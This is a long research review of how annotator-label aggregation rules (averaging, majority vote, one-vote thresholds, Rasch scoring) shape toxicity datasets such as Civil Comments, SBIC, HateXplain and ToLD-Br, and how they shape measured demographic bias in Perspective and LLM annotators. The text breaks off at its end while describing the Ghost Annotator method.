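Civil Comments contains comments posted between 2015 and 2017 through a plugin on about 50 English-language news sites. Jigsaw had annotators label them. Borkan and colleagues report that annotators rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The published label is the fraction of annotators who judged the comment toxic, so it does not show how many of the others chose "Hard to Say".

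Jigsaw used shares because it wanted developers to train models that predict the probability that an individual will find a comment toxic, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Later users usually turn the share into a yes/no label by counting 0.5 or more as toxic, and they use that label to calculate their bias scores.

The effect of a cut-off depends on the number of annotators, which varies. Jigsaw showed each comment to between three and ten people, except for some that it showed to as many as thousands for sampling and quality checks. With three annotators, the share can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 changes nothing. With five, two toxic votes become enough. If comments about one group had more annotators, the same change could affect that group more. TensorFlow's version of the dataset leaves out the number of annotators, so a share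 of 0.5 could mean two out of four or five out of ten.

The target-group labels in Civil Comments are also shares of annotators. If 40% of annotators think a comment refers to women, it counts as a comment about women with a cut-off of 0.3 but not with a cut-off of 0.5. Anyone measuring bias in the dataset therefore has to choose two cut-offs, one for toxicity and one for the target group.

### Three categories: the Social Bias Inference Corpus and HateXplain

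The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains social media posts annotated for offensiveness and implied stereotypes. Three annotators say whether each post could be offensive to anyone, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The dataset codes these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and a version with one row per post gives their average.

Scoring "maybe" as halfway between "no" and "yes" gives some different sets of answers the same average. One "yes" and two "no" answers average 0.33, as do two "maybe" answers and one "no", although nobody in the second case was sure that the post was offensive. The question also asks whether the post could offend "anyone", so an annotator can answer "yes" without being offended, and the average does not estimate how many readers would object.

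HateXplain labels each post with its annotators' most common answer. *Web(er) of Hate* lists it under both majority vote and discarded posts, because the dataset drops posts whose three annotators all chose different labels. Each of these posts has one vote for "hate speech" and one for "offensive", so a yes/no vote that counted both as toxic would label them all toxic by two to one. Discarding them can lower the share of toxic posts more for groups whose posts are harder to classify.

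### ToLD-Br: toxic if one annotator objects

*Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (Leite, Silva and colleagues, 2020) presents ToLD-Br, a dataset of 21,000 tweets in Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers chose 42 annotators from 129 volunteers at a Brazilian university, aiming for a demographic balance, though most were white. Three annotators judged each tweet, choosing from six kinds of offence or leaving it blank. The researchers counted a tweet as toxic if at least one of the three marked an offence.

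They argued that a post deserves a flag if it makes anyone uncomfortable, even if only a specific group finds it offensive. They considered this rule useful for alerting human moderators but risky for systems that remove posts automatically. Requiring all three annotators to agree would teach a model to flag only obvious offences.

The researchers published counts for three rules. The last row of this table adds the equivalent for averaging, which is the total number of votes divided by three.

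| Rule | Toxic tweets | Share toxic | LGBTQ+phobia | Misogyny | Racism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one annotator | 9,255 | 44.1% | 344 | 463 | 138 |
| At least two (majority) | 4,424 | 21.1% | 176 | 133 | 33 |
| All three | 1,490 | 7.1% | 74 | 29 | 6 |
| Sum of average labels | 5,056 | 24.1% | 198 | 208 | 59 |

The share of toxic tweets is six times as high under the loosest rule as under the strictest. The rule also changes which kind of offence appears more common. Misogyny is more common than LGBTQ+phobia if one annotator is enough, and slightly more common in the average labels, but LGBTQ+phobia is more common under majority voting, with 176 tweets to 133. LGBTQ+phobia is 3.4 times as common as racism in the average labels and 5.3 times as common in the majority labels.

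Differences in agreement explain much of this. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.68 for LGBTQ+phobia, 0.52 for misogyny and 0.48 for racism. Leite and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+phobic tweets have a more distinctive vocabulary. Majority voting thus favours the kinds of offence that annotators recognise consistently. These counts are not parity gaps, because they do not show how many tweets mentioned each group. The numbers for racism are also small.

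### Measuring Hate Speech: a score from a statistical model

For Measuring Hate Speech, Kennedy and colleagues asked annotators to rate ten aspects of each comment, including whether it calls for violence. They combined the ratings with a faceted Rasch model, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the strictness of examiners along with the ability of students. In its standard form, the model is

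log(chance of rating k / chance of rating k − 1) = h − d − s − tₖ

where h is the hatefulness of the comment, d is how extreme the aspect is, s is the annotator's reluctance to give high ratings, and tₖ is the extra step needed to move from one rating to the next. Fitting the model to all the ratings at once produces an estimate of h for each comment, which becomes its label.

Unlike an average, this score adjusts for which annotators judged the comment. Suppose two comments are equally hateful, with h = 0, and annotators answer a single yes/no question for which d and t are also 0. If one comment goes to annotators with s = −1 and the other to annotators with s = 1, the expected shares of "yes" votes are 73% and 27%. The model attributes this difference to the annotators and gives both comments the same score.

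The standard model assumes that an annotator is equally reluctant to give a high rating whatever the comment. If some annotators give higher ratings only to comments about their own group, a single value of s cannot capture this pattern, and part of the difference ends up in the comments' scores. The model also corrects for an annotator's general tendency to see more hate, although that tendency could be a legitimate opinion. Since the score is continuous, anyone who needs a yes/no label still has to choose a cut-off.

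### What later researchers can recover

Researchers can combine a dataset's labels by any rule if it includes the individual ratings. ToLD-Br, HateXplain, SBIC and Measuring Hate Speech include them, and Jigsaw later released the individual ratings for Civil Comments, which came from almost 9,000 annotators. Comparing groups of annotators also requires information about them, but 78 of the 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* report no annotator demographics.

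When a dataset publishes the share of annotators who chose a label, researchers can apply any cut-off, such as a majority, unanimity, or ToLD-Br's rule that one vote is enough. They cannot use the shares to give some annotators more weight or to separate answers by annotator group.

A majority label doesn't show how the annotators split. With three annotators, a tweet labelled toxic could have an average label of 0.67 or 1, and a tweet labelled non-toxic could have an average of 0 or 0.33. The majority labels in ToLD-Br mark 21.1% of tweets as toxic. If the dataset had published only those labels, readers could have worked out only that the average across all tweets was between 0.14 and 0.47. The individual votes show that it is 0.24.

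### How to read a Perspective score

Perspective's models are trained on the average of labels from three to ten annotators per comment (*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, 2023). According to a passage of the service's documentation that a user copied to GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. The score is therefore supposed to predict the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, not how severe the comment is.

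In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) conclude that a Perspective score does not correspond to annotator agreement, severity or how common toxicity is. They cite technical documentation in which Jigsaw describes normalising the scores against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments.

Suppose that a score is the probability that a comment is toxic when half of all comments are toxic. If only 8% are toxic, as in Civil Comments, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 26%. Rescaling that keeps comments in the same order would change mean signed error but not AUC measures. Part of any error measured against average labels could therefore come from the rescaling.

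The training labels also differ from Perspective's public definition of toxicity, which requires a comment to be both uncivil and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues report that either condition was enough under the annotation instructions, so an annotator could label a rude comment toxic even if it was unlikely to drive anyone away.

These details matter beyond Jigsaw's own datasets. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 50 that used it to measure toxicity in online discussions and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Many researchers keep only the toxicity score and convert it to a yes/no label using their own cut-off, which they often don't report.

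According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool. Perspective results were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored one collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare those scores with labels built under different rules for combining annotations.

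## Whose ratings a majority label leaves out

When a dataset includes individual ratings, researchers can check which annotators disagree with its majority labels. Many annotators often do, but differences between demographic groups are mostly modest and vary with the posts. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, draws a stronger conclusion than these ratings support, that majority voting silences minority perspectives and typically defaults to a "Western, White, male perspective".

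### How often annotators disagree with the majority

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* compares each annotator's answers with the majority label in eight yes/no tasks from three datasets. The tasks cover hate speech, sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), and six emotions, including joy and disgust. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no more often than chance. For disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement.

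The paper's comparison of demographic groups uses only the sentiment data, so it is not direct evidence about toxicity. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). But kappa varied widely within each group. If it follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator would have a higher kappa than a randomly chosen Black annotator only about 55% of the time. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38).

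Even the racial difference is less certain than its p-value suggests. The reported test has 2,387 degrees of freedom, which is impossible if each of the 1,481 annotators contributed one score. If the analysis counted some people more than once, the p-value is too low.

*Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* (Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues, 2018) examines 159,686 Wikipedia comments with ten toxicity ratings each. After the researchers removed 50 suspected spammers, only 0.09% of the remaining annotators, or about four people, always agreed with the majority. The researchers conclude that majority labels do not represent most individuals.

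That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the 4,301 annotators rated an average of about 370 comments each. Someone who agreed with the majority 98% of the time would have a 0.06% chance of agreeing on all 370. Perfect agreement also doesn't show that an annotator was careful. Most comments in the dataset are non-toxic, so spammers who gave every comment the same favourable rating agreed with the majority more often than many honest annotators did.

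Balayn and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on majority labels, using a sample that balanced clear and ambiguous comments. It matched 76% of majority labels but only 70% of individual ratings. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a classifier that gives each comment one label must miss at least three ratings when annotators split seven to three. Training on individual ratings instead raised both figures by one percentage point. Adding each annotator's age, gender and education did not improve overall accuracy, though it helped with annotators who often disagreed with the majority.

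In HateXplain, annotators highlight the words that justify their labels, which helps researchers tell careless reading from a real difference of opinion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines posts that some annotators labeled "hate speech" and others labeled "offensive". Pairs who chose different labels highlighted much the same words as pairs who agreed, so they probably read the posts in the same way but disagreed about when offensive language becomes hate speech.

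Disagreements between annotators may not affect a toxicity label. In the HateXplain test set, 42.6% of disputed posts divided annotators only between "hate speech" and "offensive". If a researcher counts both as toxic, the ratings for those posts become unanimous. HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators, so nobody can tell from the dataset which groups were outvoted.

### Disagreement by annotator group

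The Social Bias Inference Corpus records its annotators' race. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) reports that 17.4% of Black annotators and 12% of White annotators opposed a final label at least once. Taken literally, this comparison would depend heavily on how many posts each person rated. Someone who opposes 1% of final labels has a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 10 posts, 63% in 100, and 99% in 479, the average number of ratings per annotator in this dataset.

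The percentages are therefore almost certainly shares of ratings, not of people. The paper's appendix supports this, since it lists the same rates beside the number of ratings from each group.

| Annotators' race | Ratings | Opposed the final label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 117,616 | 12.2% |
| Hispanic | 8,981 | 14.3% |
| Asian | 8,719 | 14.6% |
| Black | 5,522 | 17.4% |
| Native | 550 | 7.5% |
| Other | 4,025 | 3.0% |
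| Not available | 1,725 | 23.3% |

On this reading, Black annotators opposed the final label 1.4 times as often as White annotators. But there were only about 12 Black annotators if each rated an average number of posts, so one or two unusual people could account for much of the difference. The groups may also have rated different posts. The rates for "Native" and "Other" annotators are lower than the rate for White annotators, so belonging to a small group does not by itself produce more opposition.

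*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) also links polarised toxicity ratings to annotators' ethnicity, especially for African American annotators, in all but one of its datasets.

A majority label reflects the majority of the annotator pool, which may differ from the dominant group in society. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares rules learned from each group's ratings with rules learned from majority labels. The rules that matched most closely came from the ratings of women, white people, Generation Z and people with degrees, who were the largest groups in that pool. Majority voting therefore does not always favour a male perspective.

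A few prolific annotators can also influence the labels more than the make-up of the pool does. Arhin and colleagues found that one of HateXplain's 253 annotators had rated 5,730 posts, so that person's vote counts toward 28% of the dataset's labels.

### How beliefs and stereotypes reach the label

Annotators' beliefs can affect their ratings of posts about a group and posts by its members in opposite directions. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five used African American English without being vulgar or anti-Black, and five were vulgar. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including some from an established scale of racist beliefs.

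Participants who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (r = −0.57) and less offensive (r = −0.51). They rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist (r = 0.09), but this correlation explains less than 1% of the variation in ratings. No belief or identity significantly predicted how offensive participants found these posts. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, compared with 3.59 for white participants, but the two groups' ratings of the posts in African American English did not differ significantly.

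A second study had fewer annotators and more posts, like a typical dataset. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each of 571 posts. Conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more racist, and also as more offensive. But some of these posts were vulgar, and conservatives in the first study had also rated vulgar posts that were not in African American English as more offensive.

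Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from those who scored low, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). They did not retrain Perspective on labels combined in another way, so this comparison does not show whether averaging caused the difference.

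Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, traced a similar influence from ratings to majority labels and then to classifiers. They first had 857 American adults rate the warmth and competence of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and women, and then judge 56 posts about those groups. Participants labelled 3% more posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point of competence they gave it on an eight-point scale. Their odds of disagreeing with other participants were 25% higher for each point less they gave it. Warmth had no significant effect.

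The second study used the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 trained annotators labelled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Here the researchers inferred stereotypes by measuring how closely the word for each group resembles words about competence in a model trained on Wikipedia. Annotators again disagreed more about posts mentioning groups stereotyped as less competent. But a majority was more likely to label these posts as hate speech, the reverse of what the first study would suggest.

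The researchers offer two explanations for the difference in majority labels. The Gab annotators were mostly young, liberal and trained to recognise attacks on marginalised groups. Also, the first study used seven posts about each group, whereas posts on Gab may attack marginalised groups more often. If they do, part of the difference comes from the posts, and a different aggregation rule should not remove that part.

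In the third study, classifiers trained on the majority labels produced more false positives for groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. One classifier flagged every non-hateful post that mentioned "bisexual" but rarely made this mistake for "Buddhist". For that classifier, a one-point increase in a group's competence score went with 20% fewer false positives. The highest competence score the researchers quote is 0.22, so one point is more than the whole difference between groups unless they rescaled the scores. The classifiers were also weak. The best F1 score, which accounts for both missed hate speech and false alarms, was only 48%.

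Annotators disagreed more about posts mentioning groups stereotyped as incompetent, so some of the extra false positives may be posts that a minority of annotators considered hateful. The researchers did not repeat the test with average labels.

### Why disagreement need not mean bias

Low agreement between two groups of annotators does not show whether one group is stricter, or which one. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two further measures. "Prevalence" is the share of comparisons in which the groups' labels differ. "Intensity" runs from −1 to 1 and shows how one-sided those differences are.

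Suppose two groups judge the same 100 posts and disagree on 40. If each is stricter on 20, prevalence is 0.4 and intensity is 0. Replacing one group with the other would change the labels of 40 posts but not the overall share labelled hateful. If one group is stricter on 36 posts and more lenient on 4, prevalence is still 0.4, but intensity is 0.8 and the overall share changes by 32 percentage points. In either case, the demographic parity gap changes only if the share labelled hateful shifts by different amounts for different target groups, as happens when annotators are stricter about posts on some target groups than on others.

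Giorgi and colleagues applied these measures to about 136,000 ratings in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, covering 1,950 combinations of annotator and target characteristics. They found significant differences in 900 combinations, but most were mild, and many groups that often disagreed did so in both directions, sometimes seeing more hate than other annotators and sometimes less. Men, for example, generally saw less hate, but they saw more in posts about gay people (intensity 0.74). When annotators rated attacks on their own group, ten of the 16 significant differences were towards seeing more hate and six towards seeing less.

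The number of significant differences may be too high, because the tests compare labels instead of people. Each annotator rated about 17 posts, so a few strict people can make a small group look strict. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, allowed for this by estimating each annotator's general strictness. In a smaller sample from the same dataset, they found no reliable effect of any single annotator characteristic. Combinations of characteristics did have an effect, with older conservatives giving lower ratings than younger conservatives and older liberals giving higher ratings than younger liberals.

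In a larger international dataset, Maurer and colleagues split the annotators into two random halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A pattern found in one pool may therefore not hold in another, even with the same posts and instructions and a similar mix of people.

Demographics are also poor predictors of what one person will think. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) is named after the mistake of assuming that individuals behave like the average member of their group. The researchers trained a model to predict 5,002 annotators' individual ratings in Kumar and colleagues' dataset, with a separate component for each person. Adding components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation made no significant difference, and for most groups, randomly assigned groupings did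 slightly better than the real ones.

This result does not show that groups judge alike, because the original model had already learned from each person's ratings and may have captured any information that demographics would have added. The researchers also tested only one characteristic at a time and did not examine majority labels.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, help explain why studies reach different conclusions. Giving language models information about the annotators in three datasets barely improved predictions of individuals' ratings, but it improved estimates of how groups and the whole pool would rate a post. Individual quirks largely cancel out when many ratings are combined, while differences between groups remain. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in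 ratings of the same post.

A share that small can still change the majority label. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group would call a post toxic. Group membership then explains 4% of the variation in ratings, and two people from the same group agree 52% of the time, compared with 48% for people from different groups. Yet a majority vote of 11 people would label the post toxic 75% of the time if they all came from the first group, and 25% of the time if they all came from the second.

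### What averaging preserves

Averaging keeps minority opinions in the label, but only in proportion to the minority's share of the ratings. In Sap and colleagues' first study, 13% of participants were Black. If everyone else had rated the anti-Black posts as the white participants did, the average would have been 3.62, much closer to the white average of 3.59 than to the Black average of 3.85.

The same applies to yes/no ratings. Suppose members of a target group make up 10% of the pool, and 90% of them, but only 20% of other annotators, call a post toxic. The expected average label is 0.27, compared with 0.20 if the pool had no members of the target group. A majority vote of 11 people would label the post toxic 5% of the time instead of 1%. The average reflects more of the disagreement, but it is still far from the target group's own average of 0.9, and recruiting more annotators in the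 same proportions would not bring it closer. Applying a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the difference between 0.27 and 0.20, because both would be labelled non-toxic.

Neither averaging nor majority vote can include opinions that nobody collected. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses simulated annotators to show how this happens with small panels. If 10% of the pool belongs to a minority and dataset builders assign people at random, 73% of posts with three annotators will have no one from that minority. With 15 annotators per post, the figure is 21%. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, Black annotators gave 5,522 ratings for 45,318 posts, so at least 88% of posts have no rating from anyone who identified as Black. Giving Black annotators' ratings more weight would not change the labels of those posts.

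Adding members of the target group could make labels harsher or milder, depending on the group and the posts. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than group members did to posts targeting Asian people, but higher ratings to posts targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Sap and colleagues found the opposite for the anti-Black posts in their study, which Black annotators rated as more offensive than other annotators did.

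## The same predictions scored against averaged and majority labels

If a model's predictions stay fixed and only the labels change, any change in the measured bias must come from the labels. Alipour and colleagues came closest to running this test, scoring language models against rounded averages and majority labels in five datasets. Under averaging, the models agreed less with Black annotators than with White ones in every dataset. The gap was smaller and less certain under majority vote.

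Their study compares annotator groups. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for target groups, so the evidence there is indirect.

### Five datasets, with labels built separately for each group

The merged data contain 219,359 ratings of offensiveness or hate speech. Among the merged datasets, NLPositionality has 299 posts rated by people from more than 80 countries, and POPQUORN has 1,500 online comments rated by a representative sample of US adults. "Annotators with Attitudes" is the larger set of posts from Sap and colleagues' paper of that name.

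| Dataset | Posts | Ratings per post | From Black annotators (estimate) | From White annotators (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 626 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,263 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| NLPositionality | 299 | 14.8 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| POPQUORN | 1,500 | 8.1 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 44,232 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The researchers gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same questions the annotators had answered, and asked for a rating followed by a short explanation. They combined each demographic group's annotations into two sets of labels, one by averaging and one by majority vote, and correlated each set with each model's ratings.

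They compared two groups' correlations using Steiger's Z test, which accounts for both correlations involving the same model ratings. They also bootstrapped each difference, recalculating it on 1,000 random resamples of the data. If the middle 95% of those results includes zero, the difference may be due to chance.

### Which gaps survive a change of rule

Each cell in the tables below shows one group's correlation minus another's, first using rounded averages and then using majority labels. A dagger marks a difference with p < 0.05 on Steiger's test, after correction for multiple comparisons.

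GPT-4o mini:

| Pair | Annotators with Attitudes | Measuring Hate Speech | NLPositionality | POPQUORN | Social Bias Inference Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black − White | −0.08† / −0.03† | −0.05† / −0.05† | −0.25† / −0.23† | −0.25† / −0.13† | −0.14† / −0.15† |
| Asian − White | no data | −0.08† / −0.08† | −0.01 / +0.01 | −0.19† / −0.10 | −0.10† / −0.11† |
| Hispanic − White | no data | −0.04† / −0.04 | −0.07 / −0.04 | no data | +0.02† / +0.02† |
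| Asian − Black | no data | −0.03† / −0.03† | +0.24† / +0.24† | +0.06† / +0.03 | +0.04† / +0.04† |
| Asian − Hispanic | no data | −0.04 / −0.04 | +0.06 / +0.05 | no data | −0.12† / −0.13† |
| Black − Hispanic | no data | −0.01 / −0.01 | −0.18 / −0.19 | no data | −0.16† / −0.17† |
| Men − women | −0.01 / −0.01 | −0.02† / −0.03† | −0.04 / −0.01 | −0.03 / −0.01 | +0.03† / +0.03† |

Gemini 1.5 Flash:

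| Pair | Annotators with Attitudes | Measuring Hate Speech | NLPositionality | POPQUORN | Social Bias Inference Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black − White | −0.06† / +0.01† | −0.05† / −0.03 | −0.27† / −0.18 | −0.23† / −0.12† | −0.11† / −0.11† |
| Asian − White | no data | −0.08† / −0.06 | −0.07 / +0.04 | −0.18† / −0.08 | −0.10† / −0.10† |
| Hispanic − White | no data | −0.05 / −0.04 | −0.12 / −0.09 | no data | +0.02† / +0.02† |
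| Asian − Black | no data | −0.03 / −0.03 | +0.20† / +0.22 | +0.05 / +0.04 | +0.01 / +0.01 |
| Asian − Hispanic | no data | −0.03 / −0.02 | +0.05† / +0.13† | no data | −0.12† / −0.12† |
| Black − Hispanic | no data | 0.00 / +0.01 | −0.15 / −0.09 | no data | −0.13† / −0.13† |
| Men − women | −0.02 / −0.01 | −0.02† / −0.03† | −0.05 / −0.03 | −0.03 / +0.01 | +0.03† / +0.03† |

Under the rounded average, the gap between Black and White annotators is significant in all ten tests, and none of the bootstrapped ranges includes zero. No other pair of groups shows as consistent a gap. For instance, the gap between men and women reverses direction between Measuring Hate Speech and the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

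Under majority vote, eight of the ten Black–White tests are significant. For Gemini, the NLPositionality range is −0.27 to +0.03, and for both models the range in Annotators with Attitudes reaches zero. Across all pairs, 25 of 54 differences are significant, down from 33 with averaged labels.

The order of the two groups changes most clearly in NLPositionality. GPT-4o mini correlates at 0.65 with Asian annotators and 0.66 with White annotators under averaging, but at 0.70 and 0.69 under majority vote. Gemini's correlations change from 0.55 and 0.62 to 0.64 and 0.60. A researcher who used only majority labels would report that both models agree most with Asian annotators, but the difference is not significant under either rule.

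In the Gemini table, the majority-label correlations for Annotators with Attitudes are 0.85 for Black annotators and 0.84 for White annotators, but the significance test indicates closer agreement with White annotators. This is probably because a paired test can use only posts that both groups rated, while each group's correlation uses every post that group rated. The higher correlation for Black annotators is therefore weak evidence that Gemini's predictions agree more with their labels.

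In their 2024 preprint, Alipour and colleagues call the majority-vote results "similar" but specify that the Black–White gap was consistent "when using the rounded average". Both statements are fair, because the direction of the gap seldom depends on how the labels are combined, but its size and certainty do. In the 2025 version, which adds a third model, Solar, the introduction describes the gap as consistent across all five datasets and no longer mentions how the labels were combined. Across the three models and five datasets, the average Black–White gap is 0.14 with rounded averages and 0.09 with majority labels.

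A loss of significance also does not by itself show that the two rules produce different gaps, because the researchers tested only whether each gap differed from zero. For GPT-4o mini in NLPositionality, the bootstrapped ranges under the two rules are −0.34 to −0.09 and −0.31 to −0.01, which mostly overlap. In POPQUORN they are −0.29 to −0.19 and −0.19 to −0.03, so the effect of the rule is much clearer there.

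### Why the number of ratings matters

Part of the Black–White gap may come from how many ratings each group supplied. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so a model will usually correlate better with the average of six people than with one person, even if it agrees equally well with each of them. If its ratings correlate at r₁ with one person's, and any two people's ratings correlate at ρ, its correlation with the average of k people is

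rₖ = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Suppose that, for everyone, the model's correlation with one person's ratings (r₁) is 0.42 and the correlation between two people's ratings (ρ) is 0.3. The model's correlation then rises to 0.52 with the average of two people's ratings and 0.65 with the average of six. In POPQUORN, White annotators supplied about six ratings per post and Black annotators about one. GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.67 with the White annotators' average and 0.42 with the Black annotators' average.

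Other results from POPQUORN are consistent with this. GPT-4o mini correlates at 0.58 with men's averages and 0.61 with women's, but at 0.67 with the averages of all annotators, who supplied twice as many ratings. For all six models tested, strong or weak, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with White annotators is between 1.5 and 1.8 times the correlation with Black annotators. The formula predicts a steady ratio because the number of ratings multiplies every model's correlation by the same factor. Greater disagreement among Black annotators could also produce this ratio, so it doesn't establish the cause.

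This would explain why majority voting halves the gap in POPQUORN. When a group supplies one rating for a post, averaging and majority voting give the same label, but when it supplies six ratings on a five-point scale, majority voting loses much of the information in the average. Under majority vote, GPT-4o mini's correlation with White annotators falls from 0.67 to 0.56, while its correlation with Black annotators barely changes, from 0.42 to 0.43. The gap narrows because the majority label is a noisier summary of White annotators' opinions.

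It would also explain why the combining rule hardly matters in Measuring Hate Speech and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where the Black–White gap changes by at most 0.02 for each of the three main models. Most posts in those datasets have no more than one rating from a Black annotator and about two from White annotators, so there are few ratings to combine.

Annotators with Attitudes does not fit this explanation. Extra noise would lower GPT-4o mini's correlations, but there they rise under majority vote, from 0.72 to 0.81 for Black annotators and from 0.80 to 0.84 for White annotators. Ties could explain the rise if the researchers dropped posts without a single most common answer, since the group was divided on those posts. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of ratings from each group for every post before combining them.

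These results do not cover bias against target groups. A model could agree equally well with Black and White annotators and still flag too many harmless posts about Black people. Alipour and colleagues list the target of the offensive language among the factors they did not examine. The models they used are also old; GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024.

### Scoring against individual ratings

Researchers can avoid choosing between averaging and majority vote by comparing a model with each annotator separately. Alipour and colleagues did this in a second analysis, using a regression to predict whether the model gave exactly the same rating as an annotator. The two ratings matched about 60% of the time.

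For GPT-4o mini, the regression that uses only demographics and dataset implies that a 60% match rate with White annotators would drop to about 58% with Black annotators and 56% with Asian annotators. The regression's pseudo-R² is 0.015, where 0 means that the variables don't improve the predictions at all. The demographic differences are statistically significant, but much smaller than the gap of 0.25 in POPQUORN's correlations might suggest.

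The researchers then added three possible confounders, meaning other influences that could be mistaken for the effect of demographics:

- Difficulty measures how evenly the annotators' answers to a post are spread across the possible ratings.
- Sensitivity is an annotator's rank among the people who rated the same post, from least to most offended.
- Agreement measures how close an annotator's rating is to the average for their own gender or ethnic group.

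Adding these variables and a control for how offensive the post was raises pseudo-R² to 0.213. The model matches annotators less often on difficult posts, and more often when the annotators are sensitive or close to their group's average. The pseudo-R² is the same with averaged and majority labels.

Some of that improvement follows from arithmetic, because a single rating per post cannot match every annotator when they disagree. Difficulty would therefore predict mismatches even if the model had no trouble interpreting the post.

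Controlling for the confounders slightly increased the difference between Black and White annotators for GPT-4o mini and Solar. For Gemini, the difference was no longer significant.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, also scored models against individual ratings and concluded that demographic bias is not a substantial concern. They used two toxicity datasets (NLPositionality and a set of Wikipedia comments) and POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness and politeness. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the texts with three prompts each, producing about 75,000 labels.

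Label entropy was the strongest predictor of whether a model matched an annotator. It is 0 when all the annotators agree and highest when their answers are evenly spread. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this result comes partly from the arithmetic described above. They repeated the analysis without entropy and found much the same demographic results.

Demographic differences were small and inconsistent. The models agreed more with white annotators in POPQUORN and less with them in NLPositionality. Brown and colleagues express the differences as probabilities, which ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference between groups. On the same scale, Alipour and colleagues' coefficients for Black annotators and GPT-4o mini come to about 0.48 without the confounders and 0.47 with them. So the two studies largely agree when the ground truth is one person's rating. Most of their apparent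 conflict comes from comparing correlations with combined labels to rates of matching individuals' labels.

Match rates don't show whether a model is harsher or milder than the annotators. On a five-point scale, an exact-match test counts a one-point miss the same as a four-point miss. Brown and colleagues merged all non-white annotators into one category, so they could not have detected a gap specific to Black annotators.

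If annotators' ratings depend mostly on the text, large demographic differences would be surprising. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) found that annotators' demographics explained about 8% of the variation in yes/no judgements of sexism in tweets.

### The Ghost Annotator and young African men

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Brown and colleagues, reporting a "consistent and robust pattern of demographic misalignment". Both studies used individual ratings, so the choice between averaging and voting cannot explain their disagreement.

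The method starts from "ghost predictions", labels that a model predicted but no annotator chose. It scores how unusual each of these predictions is and summarises the model by the quartiles of its scores. It summarises each annotator in a similar way, using the mismatch between that person's ratings and the model's predictions, and then measures which annotators' profiles most resemble the model's.

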